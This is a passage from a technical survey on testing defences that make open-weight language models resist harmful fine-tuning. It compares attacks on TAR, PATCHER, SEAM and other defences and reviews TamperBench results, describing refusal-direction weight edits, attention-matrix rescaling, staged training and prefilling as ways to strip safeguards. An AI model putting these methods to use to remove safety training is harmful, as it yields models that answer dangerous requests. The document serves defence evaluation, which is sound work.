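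This is a good answer to the objection that the method itself was at fault. But models called TAR can also differ in ways that affect a test, so an evaluator should record exactly which weights they attacked. Repeating the prompts that exposed the old weakness only tests whether the repair worked. To find out whether the new models have similar weaknesses, an evaluator needs prompts that the designers haven't seen.

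Rebuilding someone else's defence creates more chances for mistakes. PATCHER's designers trained TAR themselves on two Qwen models. After their default attack, the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench was above 91% for TAR on both models, compared with about 56% for ordinary safety training. They ran out of memory when training TAR on Llama3-8B, so they used the weights that TAR's designers had released. For Llama3-8B, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports an ASR of 80.8% for TAR and 90.7% for ordinary safety training.

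TAR did much worse than ordinary safety training where the team had rebuilt it, and somewhat better where they used the official weights. This is a good reason to test official weights when they exist. When they don't, the evaluator should first reproduce one of the designers' own results. The comparison doesn't prove that the rebuilt versions were faulty, because the models differ and the official version still did worse on the BeaverTails prompts.

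### The prompt template

A template is the fixed text that software puts around every request, such as a general instruction and the markers that show where the request ends and the answer begins. The PATCHER experiments all used the same template, so they don't show how much of the protection depends on that template.

An evaluator can run the attack once with the defender's template and once with a different one, then test each attacked model with both, since testing with only the defender's template could miss a successful attack. If the model trained with the different template answers harmful requests in that template but still refuses them in the defender's, the attack has succeeded, because someone who runs the model on their own machine can choose the template.

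As with jailbreak-tuning, the evaluator also needs ASR for both templates before any fine-tuning.

### The order of the stages

An attacker can also keep the same examples and change when the model sees them. PATCHER's default attack mixes school mathematics with harmful examples throughout its 2,000 steps. One variant trains on mathematics for 1,600 steps and then on harmful examples for 400, and another reverses the order. At four examples per step, all three attacks use about 1,600 harmful examples. The table gives ASR averaged over the three sets of test prompts.

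| Defence | Mixed throughout | Mathematics first | Harmful examples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 51.1% | 44.5% | 30.2% |
| PATCHER | 20.9% | 30.8% | 21.9% |
| Booster | 54.9% | 63.5% | 40.9% |
| Vaccine | 64.3% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| TAR | 88.1% | 87.7% | 74.8% |

PATCHER has the lowest average in every column, but its advantage over ordinary safety training shrinks when the attack uses the mathematics and the harmful examples in separate stages. SGR is 59 for the mixed attack, 31 when the mathematics comes first and 27 when the harmful examples come first.

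Training on the mathematics before the harmful data made the attack weaker against ordinary safety training but stronger against PATCHER. One possible reason is that PATCHER's simulated attacks always start from the current defended weights. In the staged attack, 1,600 steps of mathematics move the weights before the harmful training starts, possibly to a point that the simulated attacks never started from.

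The mathematics stage may also have had no effect, and 400 harmful steps in a row may work better against PATCHER than the same examples scattered through a longer run. A run of 400 harmful steps from the released weights would separate the two explanations. PATCHER trains against 300 steps of this kind, so it should resist the run well. If it does, the mathematics stage made the difference. The reported results include no standard deviations for the staged attacks and no ability scores, so an evaluator would have to add both.

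The designers suggest that ending with mathematics lowered ASR because it partly restored the model's refusals. An attacker could avoid this by stopping after step 400. Evaluators of a staged attack should therefore save a checkpoint at the end of every stage, because the last one may not be the most harmful.

TAR was vulnerable to harmless training followed by harmful training until its designers added that sequence to the simulated attacks. PATCHER's designers could try the same fix, which would be worth doing even if few attackers chose the sequence deliberately. People often fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes and publish the results, so an attacker may start from one of these models without knowing that it makes the attack easier.

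### Rewriting the weights without changing the outputs

Different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to training. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same output as one that multiplies it by 20 and then by 0.3, because both multiply it by 6 overall. Adding 0.1 to the second factor raises the product from 6 to 6.2 in the first network ($2 \times 3.1$) and from 6 to 8 in the second ($20 \times 0.4$).

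Li and colleagues used this fact in the attention rescaling attack. An attention layer decides how strongly each part of the input should influence each other part. To do this it computes queries and keys with the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and multiplies them together. If $x$ is the input, with one row for each part, the scores are proportional to

$$x\,W_Q W_K^{\top} x^{\top}$$

The attacker multiplies $W_Q$ by a number $c$ and divides $W_K$ by $c$, which leaves the scores as they were. Now suppose that fine-tuning adds an update $\Delta$ to the key matrix. The new scores are

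$$x\,(cW_Q)\left(\frac{W_K}{c} + \Delta\right)^{\!\top} x^{\top} = x\,W_Q W_K^{\top} x^{\top} + c\,x\,W_Q \Delta^{\top} x^{\top}$$

so the update has $c$ times its usual effect. An update to the query matrix has only $1/c$ of its usual effect. The attacker treats the other two matrices in the layer, for values and outputs, in the same way.

Li and colleagues rescaled all 32 attention layers of the image generator and then ran the original LoRA attack with no other changes. They rescaled the undefended model by the same factor for the reference runs. The table gives SGR for some of the five artists and the average over all of them.

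| Defence and artist | Original weights | $c = 3$ | $c = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA, Thomas Kinkade | 18.4 | 14.1 | 4.8 |
| IMMA, Kelly McKernan | 23.6 | 18.9 | 12.9 |
| IMMA, average | 20.0 | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| CLAMP, Thomas Kinkade | 30.5 | 19.5 | 7.0 |
| CLAMP, Tyler Edlin | 40.1 | 39.0 | 16.9 |
| CLAMP, average | 29.5 | 23.6 | 9.6 |

CLAMP's protection of Kinkade's style fell from 30.52 to 7.01. On average, both defences lost a lot of protection, although CLAMP lost almost nothing on Edlin's style at $c = 3$.

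Rescaling helped the attacker only against defended models. At $c = 10$, the model's average similarity to the artists' work rose by 0.053 with IMMA and by 0.088 with CLAMP, but fell by 0.021 with no defence.

The attack may have worked for the same reason as a higher learning rate. With an optimiser such as Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, setting $c = 10$ is roughly like raising the learning rate tenfold for keys and values and cutting it to a tenth for queries and outputs. CLAMP's average SGR was 9.6 after this rescaling and 9.2 after a tenfold increase in the ordinary learning rate, although IMMA lost more from the learning rate. An evaluator could test this explanation by giving each matrix its own learning rate without rescaling the weights. If the results match those of the rescaled run, the weakness lies in how the defence handles step size. Even then,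 a defender who had tried many values of a single learning rate would not have tested this case.

The released model and the rescaled model give the same output for every input, yet the rescaled one is much easier to train on an artist's style. The difference must therefore lie in how the weights represent the computation, so prompting would not reveal it. A defender whose model loses its protection this way can claim only to have made the ability harder to recover from one particular set of weights, not to have removed it. If a model never learned a fact because developers filtered it out of the training data, rescaling can't add it.

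A defender could also use rescaling to hinder an attacker's fine-tuning. Writing 6 as $0.002 \times 3{,}000$ makes the product extremely sensitive to changes in the first factor and almost insensitive to changes in the second, so one learning rate no longer suits both. This would make ordinary fine-tuning difficult without reducing the released model's abilities. But an attacker could rebalance the factors before training, with no data and very little compute. Evaluators should try this rebalancing on any defence that is claimed to slow training.

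Li and colleagues tested rescaling only on the image generator. Language models have the same pairs of matrices in their attention layers, so the test should be easy to apply to them. The evaluator should first confirm that the rescaled model still gives the same outputs. Choosing a power of two for $c$ helps because multiplying or dividing by it normally introduces no rounding error.

### Merging and quantisation

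Other common changes to the weights do alter the outputs, but usually slightly. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on a smaller machine. Merging combines the weights of related models, often by averaging them. Neither PATCHER's designers nor Li and colleagues tested these changes in their adaptive attacks. Some arithmetic suggests why an evaluator should.

Quantising a model can move a weight further than PATCHER's whole simulated attack, which can move it by about 0.003. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.1, and a 4-bit format rounds each weight in the group to one of 15 evenly spaced values between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The values are about 0.014 apart, so rounding can move a weight by up to 0.007, more than twice as far as the attack. Rounding errors point in no particular direction, so they may do much less damage than an attack of the same size.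 But people often quantise models, and some then fine-tune the result. An evaluator can measure ASR after quantisation alone, then attack both the original and the quantised model.

A realistic attacker might merge the immunised model with a harmful version of a related model, such as an earlier release from the same developer. Merging it with its own undefended original is a less interesting test, because an attacker who has the original doesn't need the immunised model. PATCHER might do fairly well against the realistic attack, because it trains the model to stay safe after someone adds an attack vector to its weights. But it computes those vectors from the model's own weights, and a vector from a related model could point in a different direction. The evaluator should merge the same harmful model with the undefended one for comparison, and check the merged models' abilities, since merging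 can damage any model.

### Attacks without fine-tuning

An attacker who has the weights can also skip training. Kuo and colleagues tested two ways to do this, abliteration and prefilling. In abliteration, the attacker compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to estimate which direction in those activations is associated with refusing, then edits the weights to suppress it. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. This exploits the fact that a refusal usually comes at the start of an answer.

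They applied both attacks to versions of Llama-3.1-8B with SEAM and TAR, and to the original model, which had only ordinary refusal training.

| Test prompts | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Original | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | Original | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
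| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |

Prefilling had a modest effect, though Kuo and colleagues used one fixed opening and did not try to improve it. The weight edit almost erased SEAM's advantage over the original model. This makes sense because only harmful gradient steps trigger SEAM's self-destruction, and this attacker takes none. After one such edit, SEAM's accuracy on MMLU fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

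The figures for weight edits need some care, however, because Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a prompt as broken if any version answered it harmfully. A version chosen at random had an ASR of 4% against SEAM on either set of prompts. If each of the 96 versions had succeeded on an independent 4% of the prompts, the combined ASR would have been 98%, even though each version refused nearly everything. The no-attack column doesn't include repeated attempts, so a fairer control would also sample the unedited model's answers 96 times.

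Kuo and colleagues address much of this problem by also choosing one edited version using a separate set of prompts. Against SEAM, that version had an ASR of 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, so the attack doesn't depend on having 96 attempts. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it reached only 8%, but choosing five versions in the same way raised the figure to 90%. Against TAR, the single version reached 6% on BeaverTails and 30% on AdvBench.

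It is unclear how well TAR resists weight edits. For the full search on HarmBench, Kuo and colleagues report an ASR against TAR of 33% in one table and 77% in another. Their version of TAR answered 29% of the HarmBench requests harmfully before any attack, so the claim that safeguarded models start below 10% doesn't hold for it. In a separate experiment with the same base model and the BeaverTails prompts, the weight edit reached 83% against TAR, not 26%. Kuo and colleagues trained TAR with simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, whereas its designers used 64. TAR scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original model, so some of its apparent resistance may come from a general loss of ability.

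Some defences against fine-tuning are less vulnerable to attacks that involve no training. In the PATCHER paper's tests, a search for an optimised string of text had an ASR of 15.0% against PATCHER and 53.5% against ordinary safety training on AdvBench. For an attack that put examples of compliance in the prompt, the figures were 1.5% and 12.0%. The search ran for only 50 rounds, compared with the 250 that Li and colleagues used, and the tests did not include weight edits. Still, training against changes in the weights seems to have given PATCHER some protection against changes in the prompt.

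*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a standard for open weights, because someone running a model on their own machine can change its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. The study applies such changes to three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a model made safer during pretraining, and a small Llama model with a self-destruction defence. Including the second model is useful because an evaluator who tests only defences added after pretraining can't tell whether the timing matters.

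Like benign fine-tuning, a weight edit is a quick way to check whether a defence has removed knowledge or only hidden it. A failed edit is less informative than a successful one, because refusal may depend on more than one direction in the activations.

### Training against weight edits

Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. It is a look-ahead defence like TAR, but it simulates a weight edit instead of a training run. At each step, the software makes an edited copy of the model for every layer and keeps the copy in which the edit lowers the harmful loss most. Write $\tilde\theta$ for the weights of that copy. The defence loss is essentially

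$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = -\gamma_1 \log \mathcal{L}_h(\tilde\theta) + \gamma_2\,\mathcal{L}_{+}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{+}$ is the loss on answers that the defender wants, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are weights. Minimising the first term makes harmful answers less likely after the edit. The second preserves the behaviour of the released model. As in TAR, the software computes the gradient of the first term at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

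On Gemma3-1B, ART lowered the ASR of weight edits on BeaverTails from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM lowered ASR from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered ASR from 76% to 55%. ART alone raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%, but adding it to TAR cut them from 13.5% to 5%.

A test on Llama-3.1-8B compared weight edits with fine-tuning.

| Defence | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after a weight edit |
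|---|---|---|
| None beyond refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both attacks, but each attack still produced a model that answered a large share of harmful requests.

Kuo and colleagues tested ART mainly with the kind of edit it simulates, which changes one layer at a time. An adaptive test would use a different kind of edit, such as one spread over several layers, and apply the same edit to the original model for comparison.

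## Combining the attacks and judging how much of the attack surface is covered

An attacker can change the optimiser, data, objective and pipeline at once, and some changes only work together. Evaluators cannot run every combination, so they have to choose which ones to run and then work out how much of the attack surface those runs covered.

### Spending a limited budget

Suppose an evaluator wants to try three update rules, five learning rates, four training lengths and two choices of trained parameters. They also have four harmful datasets, three shares of benign data, three objectives, two prompt templates and two orders of stages. None of these lists is long, but the number of attack configurations is

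$$3 \times 5 \times 4 \times 2 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 17{,}280.$$

Running each configuration with three seeds, on both the immunised and the undefended model, requires 103,680 runs. At one GPU-hour per run, the grid would take nearly 12 years on one GPU. A rich laboratory could finish it in six weeks on a hundred GPUs, but adding four batch sizes would extend that to six months. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive. They add that nobody yet has a general understanding of which configurations a test needs and which are redundant.

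Changing one factor at a time from a default attack requires far fewer configurations. The same lists give only 20, the default and 19 single changes. This is also the best way to find causes, because if ASR jumps when only the template changes, the template is responsible. Li and colleagues recommend first stating what the test holds fixed, then varying each choice separately, and only then combining them.

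But testing changes one at a time can miss the worst attack. In a hypothetical case, the attack success rate is 10% under the default attack, 12% with a higher learning rate and 11% with benign examples added. Making both changes together might raise it to 60%, because the benign examples keep the model competent while the larger steps move its weights out of the region the defence protects. An evaluator who tested each change only separately would conclude that neither mattered.

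Combining every change that worked alone isn't a reliable substitute for a search either. Li and colleagues combined new images, new captions and gradient-guided changes, and the combination gave the lowest SGR in seven of ten pairings of defence and artist and tied for lowest in an eighth. In one of the other two, IMMA's protection of Tyler Edlin's style, the new captions alone cut SGR to 8.98, while the combination cut it only to 12.91.

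So the second stage should be a search over several factors together, for the configuration that solves

$$\max_{c \in C}\; \text{ASR}\big(\mathcal{A}(\theta; c)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{Ability}\big(\mathcal{A}(\theta; c)\big) \ge b.$$

The evaluator can pick configurations at random or use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next configuration. The search itself should apply the ability condition. Otherwise, most runs may use settings that destroy the model's abilities.

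With 200 runs, for example, an evaluator could use 40 to try each of the 20 configurations once on the immunised model and once on the undefended one. Another 120 could go to joint searches, 60 on each model. The last 40 would repeat the four best configurations with five new seeds on each model. The exact split is a matter of judgement, but the evaluator should set aside the runs for repeats at the start, because it is tempting to use them for more searching.

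Results from changing one factor at a time can narrow the joint search, but an evaluator shouldn't drop a factor just because changing it alone had no effect. The factor still belongs in the search if the defence's loss depends on an assumption about it.

### Why the best run needs a fresh test

A search reports its best run, and the best of many runs usually looks better than it is. Suppose 50 configurations are all equally good, with a true ASR of 40%, and the measured values vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the values follow a normal distribution, the highest of $n$ results is on average

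$$\mu + \sigma\, m_n$$

where $\mu$ is the true average, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $m_n$ the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 50 runs $m_n$ is about 2.25, so the best run should score about 44.5% although it is no better than the rest. The excess is about 3.1 points for 10 runs, 5.5 for 200 and 6.5 for 1,000.

An attacker gains from those 4.5 points only to the extent that the variation comes from the training runs. In that case the best model is more harmful than the others, and the attacker can keep it and delete the rest. If the variation comes only from the choice of test prompts and the judge's mistakes, all 50 models are equally harmful and the advantage will disappear on new prompts. If each source contributes half the variance, about half of the 4.5 points will remain on new prompts.

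The winning attack therefore needs two fresh tests. Scoring the saved weights on prompts that the search never used measures how harmful the attacker's best model is. To explain why a defence failed, it also helps to know whether the winning configuration itself is better, which can be checked by repeating it with new seeds.

The evaluator needs to run a search of the same size on the undefended model. Suppose immunisation makes no difference and both models have a true ASR of 40%. Comparing the best of 50 attacks on the immunised model with a single reference run on the undefended model would give ASRs of 44.5% and 40%, and an SGR of about $-11$. Immunisation would seem to have helped the attacker, but only because the evaluator ran more attacks on the immunised model.

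Defence designers can also pick a lucky result. If they build 30 versions of a defence and choose the one with the lowest ASR after an attack, they should attack that version again before reporting a figure.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published joint search on this question, testing 21 open-weight models against nine attacks tuned to each model. (Dahlgren and Muhamed's TAMPERTEST is a separate project.) The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have up to 8 billion parameters. Five of them are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence already built in, tested using the weights that each defence's designers released.

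For eight of the attacks, the team ran 40 trials on every model. They used a Bayesian optimiser to choose the learning rate (0.000001 to 0.001), the number of steps (16 to 1,024), the learning-rate schedule, one of three prompt templates and, for LoRA attacks, the rank. Each attack trained the model on 1,350 examples with the AdamW optimiser. The ninth attack optimises a few artificial input tokens and leaves the weights unchanged. It takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run, so the team used settings from earlier work instead of searching for them.

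They scored harm with StrongREJECT, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. From the 40 trials, they kept those in which ability fell by no more than 10% of the model's starting score, and reported the one with the highest harm score. Without this limit, full-parameter training produced a Qwen3-8B that counted as very harmful but scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

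All 21 models failed by this measure, because the worst attack on each one reached a harm score above 0.74. The table gives the average over all models for the six attacks that fine-tune on harmful examples.

| Attack | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full-parameter fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a backdoor phrase | 0.79 |
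| Fine-tuning on examples translated into French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a change of style | 0.76 |

Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, which gives the model a reason to comply that conflicts with its reason to refuse, was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models. Its lead was small, though, and plain full-parameter training alone would have given nearly the same average. Other attacks were more damaging on the remaining seven models, which is a reason to run more than one. The artificial tokens had comparatively little effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while fine-tuning on harmless text from books still made models more harmful with little loss of ability.

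Harm scores also depend on how capable a model is. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. Both refused about equally often, but the smaller model wrote worse answers. The team also tested larger models in a shorter search, and their size didn't protect them. Under a LoRA attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86.

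Four of the five built-in defences made little difference to malicious attacks. Models defended with CRL, which trains a model to cluster its activations on harmful prompts, averaged 0.85, the same as the undefended model. CRL helped against harmless fine-tuning, with an average of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. In a February 2026 abstract, Hossain and colleagues named the same defence, then called Triplet, as a leading one. The later version of the paper omits that claim and reports that current defences largely fail.

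TAR is a partial exception. It lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12, and after malicious attacks the model still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. With a second judge, which Hossain and colleagues could run locally, the benefit was much larger, with an average of 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. But TAR scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop was due to formatting, because TAR often wrote out an answer without giving its letter, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 24%.

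Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. With Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune, which fine-tunes a small set of neurons linked to refusal, the average harm score after an attack stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. T-Vaccine and CTRL, which rewrites the training data, left the Llama models scoring 7% to 9% on MMLU-Pro, no better than guessing, and harm scores after an attack still averaged at least 0.70.

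Some of these failures may be due to the reimplementations rather than the methods. The team found no benefit from RSN-Tune with either their own code or the original, and ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's data damaged the model just as much as CTRL did. For Booster, they first confirmed that the defence worked in a simpler test, where it cut the harm score on Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03. This makes its failure under the full search more convincing.

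The search may also understate what an attacker can do, because the optimiser maximised the harm score without considering ability, and the team applied the 10% limit only afterwards. On a model that collapses easily, many of the 40 trials could therefore be unusable. The limit is also relative to each model's own starting score, so a defended model that starts at the level of guessing can hardly break it. An attack can then count as successful even though the attacker ends up with a very weak model. Comparing with the undefended model's ability would avoid this.

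Each reported score is also the maximum of up to 40 results, so it is biased upward, as described above. A bias of a few hundredths can't explain harm scores above 0.74, but it is a good reason to ignore gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 between defences.

Results on an undefended model can easily lead evaluators to drop a factor too early. In a side experiment, Hossain and colleagues tried SGD and AdaFactor as well as AdamW in a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no immunisation. The strongest attacks still used AdamW. Raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 helped more, lifting the best harm scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7. This supports AdamW as a default against ordinary models, but a defence like CONDNUM, which relies on the attacker's optimiser, would need its own comparison.

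### When the defender gets another turn

So far the attacker has moved last. That is the right order for judging a model whose weights are already public, because the defender can't recall it. When judging a defence method, it is fair to let the defender see the attack and rebuild the defence, because future models could use the improved version.

Li and colleagues tried two repairs of this kind on image generators. New captions had weakened IMMA, so they immunised again with five prompts instead of one. A tripled learning rate had weakened both IMMA and CLAMP, so they immunised again using that rate in the simulated attack. The table gives the average SGR over the five artists.

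| Defence | Attack | Original defence | Rebuilt defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | Original attack | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| IMMA | New captions | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| IMMA | Tripled learning rate | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| CLAMP | Tripled learning rate | 20.6 | 14.7 |

Neither repair restored the protection. CLAMP even did worse on average when the defender knew the attacker's learning rate, though its results varied a lot between seeds.

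These tests show that the obvious repair fails, but a determined defender would do more. All five prompts contained the artist's name, so a defender who understood the attack would have added descriptions without names. In the learning-rate test, Li and colleagues changed one setting and reran the immunisation, whereas a designer would probably retune the rest of the method too. They leave stronger immunisation to future work.

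TamperBench includes a more thorough version. Hossain and colleagues weakened their LoRA attack by limiting it to at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and found its best settings against each undefended model. They then tuned Booster and a version of TAR to resist that attack, and searched again for the best attacks on the tuned models. Against the weak attack, tuning lowered Booster's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. It lowered TAR's score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every version scored at least 0.82.

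Searching again after the defender's turn was right, because the best attack against the old model may not be the best against the new one. The 0.07 is therefore good evidence that tuning can produce real resistance to a small attack. The 0.82 is weaker evidence about what tuning can achieve, because the defender never tuned against the strong attack.

Attacks and repairs could alternate for ever, so it helps to fix the rules before starting. One sensible rule is to give the defender one more turn after a successful attack, and then give the attacker the last turn. The evaluator should keep some attacks secret. For example, if the defender sees a higher learning rate and a new dataset, the final test should also include a new template and a preference loss. A repair that also stops the attacks the defender didn't see is probably a more general fix, rather than a patch for the ones it saw.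 The rebuilt model also has to pass the tests of ordinary ability and benign fine-tuning again.

Training against more attacks doesn't make up for a lack of variety among them. In AntiDote, the attacking network and the defended model take turns throughout training, so the defender keeps responding to a changing attack, but every attack is a set of LoRA matrices from the same network. Casper and colleagues criticise defences that train against simulated tampering for a similar reason, and suggest that more varied attacks might give protection that generalises better.

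A fine-tuning service can replace its model after each new attack, so a defence that is easy to repair is more useful there than in an open release.

### Counting attacks and measuring coverage

Defence papers often report how many attacks they ran, but the count alone shows little about how much of the attack surface they covered. *AntiDote*, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, reports 52 attacks, twice the 26 in TAR's biosecurity test. If 52 attacks differed only in learning rate, they would still cover just one option in one dimension.

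The table shows which options each of six evaluations varied. "Part" means the evaluation varied the option in a limited way, such as in a side experiment or on one kind of model. A dash means the evaluation's main tests are not known to have varied the option. The AntiDote column is based on the fine-tuning attacks described in the main paper.

| Dimension and option | TAR | AntiDote | Qi and colleagues | TamperBench | PATCHER | Li and colleagues |
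|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation: learning rate | yes | – | – | yes | part | yes |
| Optimisation: number of steps | yes | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| Optimisation: update rule | yes | – | – | part | yes | part |
| Optimisation: trained parameters | yes | – | – | yes | – | part |
| Data: another source of harmful examples | yes | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Data: share of harmful examples | – | yes | – | part | yes | – |
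| Data: harmless examples only | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Data: reworded or translated prompts | – | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Data: examples fitted to the defended model | – | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Objective: preference loss | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Objective: reinforcement learning | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Pipeline: training software | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Pipeline: prompt template | – | – | yes | yes | – | – |
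| Pipeline: order of stages | yes | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Pipeline: rescaled weights | – | – | – | – | – | part |
| Pipeline: merging, quantising or pruning first | – | – | – | – | – | – |

AntiDote is tested against the most attacks, 52, but its column has the fewest entries. Some of the attacks alter the weights directly, but the four that Sanyal and colleagues discuss by name are all prompts, such as role-play and distracting instructions, which fall outside the four dimensions. The main fine-tuning test mixes harmful and benign examples in a 20:80 ratio, and the paper also tries other ratios.

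A narrow test can hide a defence's weaknesses, as Booster's results show. In the AntiDote evaluation, Llama-3.1-8B with Booster gave harmful answers 8.8% of the time after the 20-to-80 attack, compared with 38.1% with ordinary training. In TamperBench, after a search over attacks with entirely harmful data, Booster scored within 0.04 of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The models and judges differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but someone who read only the AntiDote paper would think Booster was a strong defence.

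Qi and colleagues also have few marks in the table, but their work was among the most informative because they chose changes that the designers had overlooked. A few well-chosen runs can refute a claim, so the coverage of a test matters mainly when the defence survives.

Two rows have no marks. None of these evaluations is known to have attacked an immunised model with reinforcement learning, or to have merged, quantised or pruned one before fine-tuning it. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet studied the second group of changes as attacks on tamper-resistant methods. They said the same of distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of the old one.

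The objective is the least covered dimension, with a single mark. Eight of TamperBench's nine attacks change the weights, and all eight minimise the ordinary prediction loss. Its harmful examples also come from one collection, including those the team translated or rewrote as jailbreaks.

The marks in a row don't add up to a complete test either. Li and colleagues rescaled the weights of an image generator, PATCHER's designers used a preference loss on small language models, and Qi and colleagues changed the software for RepNoise and TAR. Nobody has tested any one defence against every option tried so far, or searched jointly over all four dimensions. An evaluator would learn more by testing one defence against every option in the table than by trying another hundred learning rates.

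Reporting how often each attack was needed would be more useful than reporting how many attacks were run. Suppose an evaluator runs ten attacks on twenty defended models. If nine of the attacks succeed only on models that the tenth also breaks, those nine did not change the verdict on any model, and later tests could drop them. An attack that breaks even one model that resisted all the others should be kept. These counts would begin to answer the question of redundancy that Casper and colleagues raise, though a new defence could make a redundant attack useful again.

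### Could a test ever be complete?

There is a good argument that no test could cover the whole attack surface. Every defence fails against an attacker with unlimited training and data, so Casper and colleagues say that tamper resistance can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". A complete test therefore needs some limit on the attacker, but even a tight limit leaves too many attacks to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible training files only 1,000 tokens long. People also keep inventing new optimisers and training methods after the defender has released the model.

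Testing a random sample of configurations can't rule out a successful attack. Suppose an evaluator draws 300 configurations at random from the grid of 17,280 and none succeeds. Since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the configurations work. But that still leaves room for as many as 170 successful attacks, and an attacker who has studied the defence won't choose at random. The calculation also doesn't cover attacks outside the grid.

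One response is for a defender to claim only that no attack using less than a stated amount of resources will produce a model that is both harmful and competent, rather than that the model resists harmful fine-tuning. Testing still can't prove this narrower claim, but an evaluator knows exactly what would refute it, and people can compare the resources the attack needs with those the attacker's alternatives need.

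The resources an attack needs are hard to state because a defence can look strong by one measure and weak by another. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as possible measures, and point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The total should also include the search for a working attack, so if an attacker has to try 40 configurations, all 40 count. But only the first attacker needs these resources, because once somebody uploads the attacked weights, everyone else can download them. Thousands of text models with their safeguards removed are already available this way.

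Another reply is to prove something about a whole class of attacks at once. Suppose the harmful loss can't change by more than $K$ per unit of distance that the weights move. An attacker who needs to bring it down from $\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$ to $\tau_h$ must then move the weights by at least

$$\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \tau_h}{K}.$$

This holds for every optimiser, dataset, objective and pipeline, including ones that nobody has invented yet, so the evaluator doesn't have to list them. But nothing stops an attacker from moving the weights further. In an invented example with a starting loss of 6, a target of 2 and $K = 100$, the attacker needs to move them by only 0.04. Distance is also a poor measure of effort, because rescaling the attention matrices moves the weights a long way with almost no work and without changing any output. A useful proof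 would have to limit something that attackers can't easily get, such as computation or information, and nobody has yet found one that works for large language models.

It is easier to prove something about a particular algorithm, as CONDNUM and PATCHER do, but an attacker can get around such a proof by changing a setting.

The third reply is to remove the knowledge attackers are looking for, so the defender doesn't need a list of attackers. Anyone who attacks O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models has to supply the missing knowledge, and how hard it is to obtain doesn't depend much on the attack configuration.

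Filtering works only for some kinds of harm. According to Casper and colleagues, the evidence so far is more encouraging for filtering out whole fields of science or engineering than for filtering out general behaviour, such as toxicity, or narrow scientific topics. They also cite Wallace and colleagues, who found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. In computer security, the knowledge needed for attack and defence overlaps so much that removing one may remove the other. A model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless text, and a model with a search tool can look it up. The evaluator's remaining work is therefore mostly about data and tools.

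### How much partial resistance is worth

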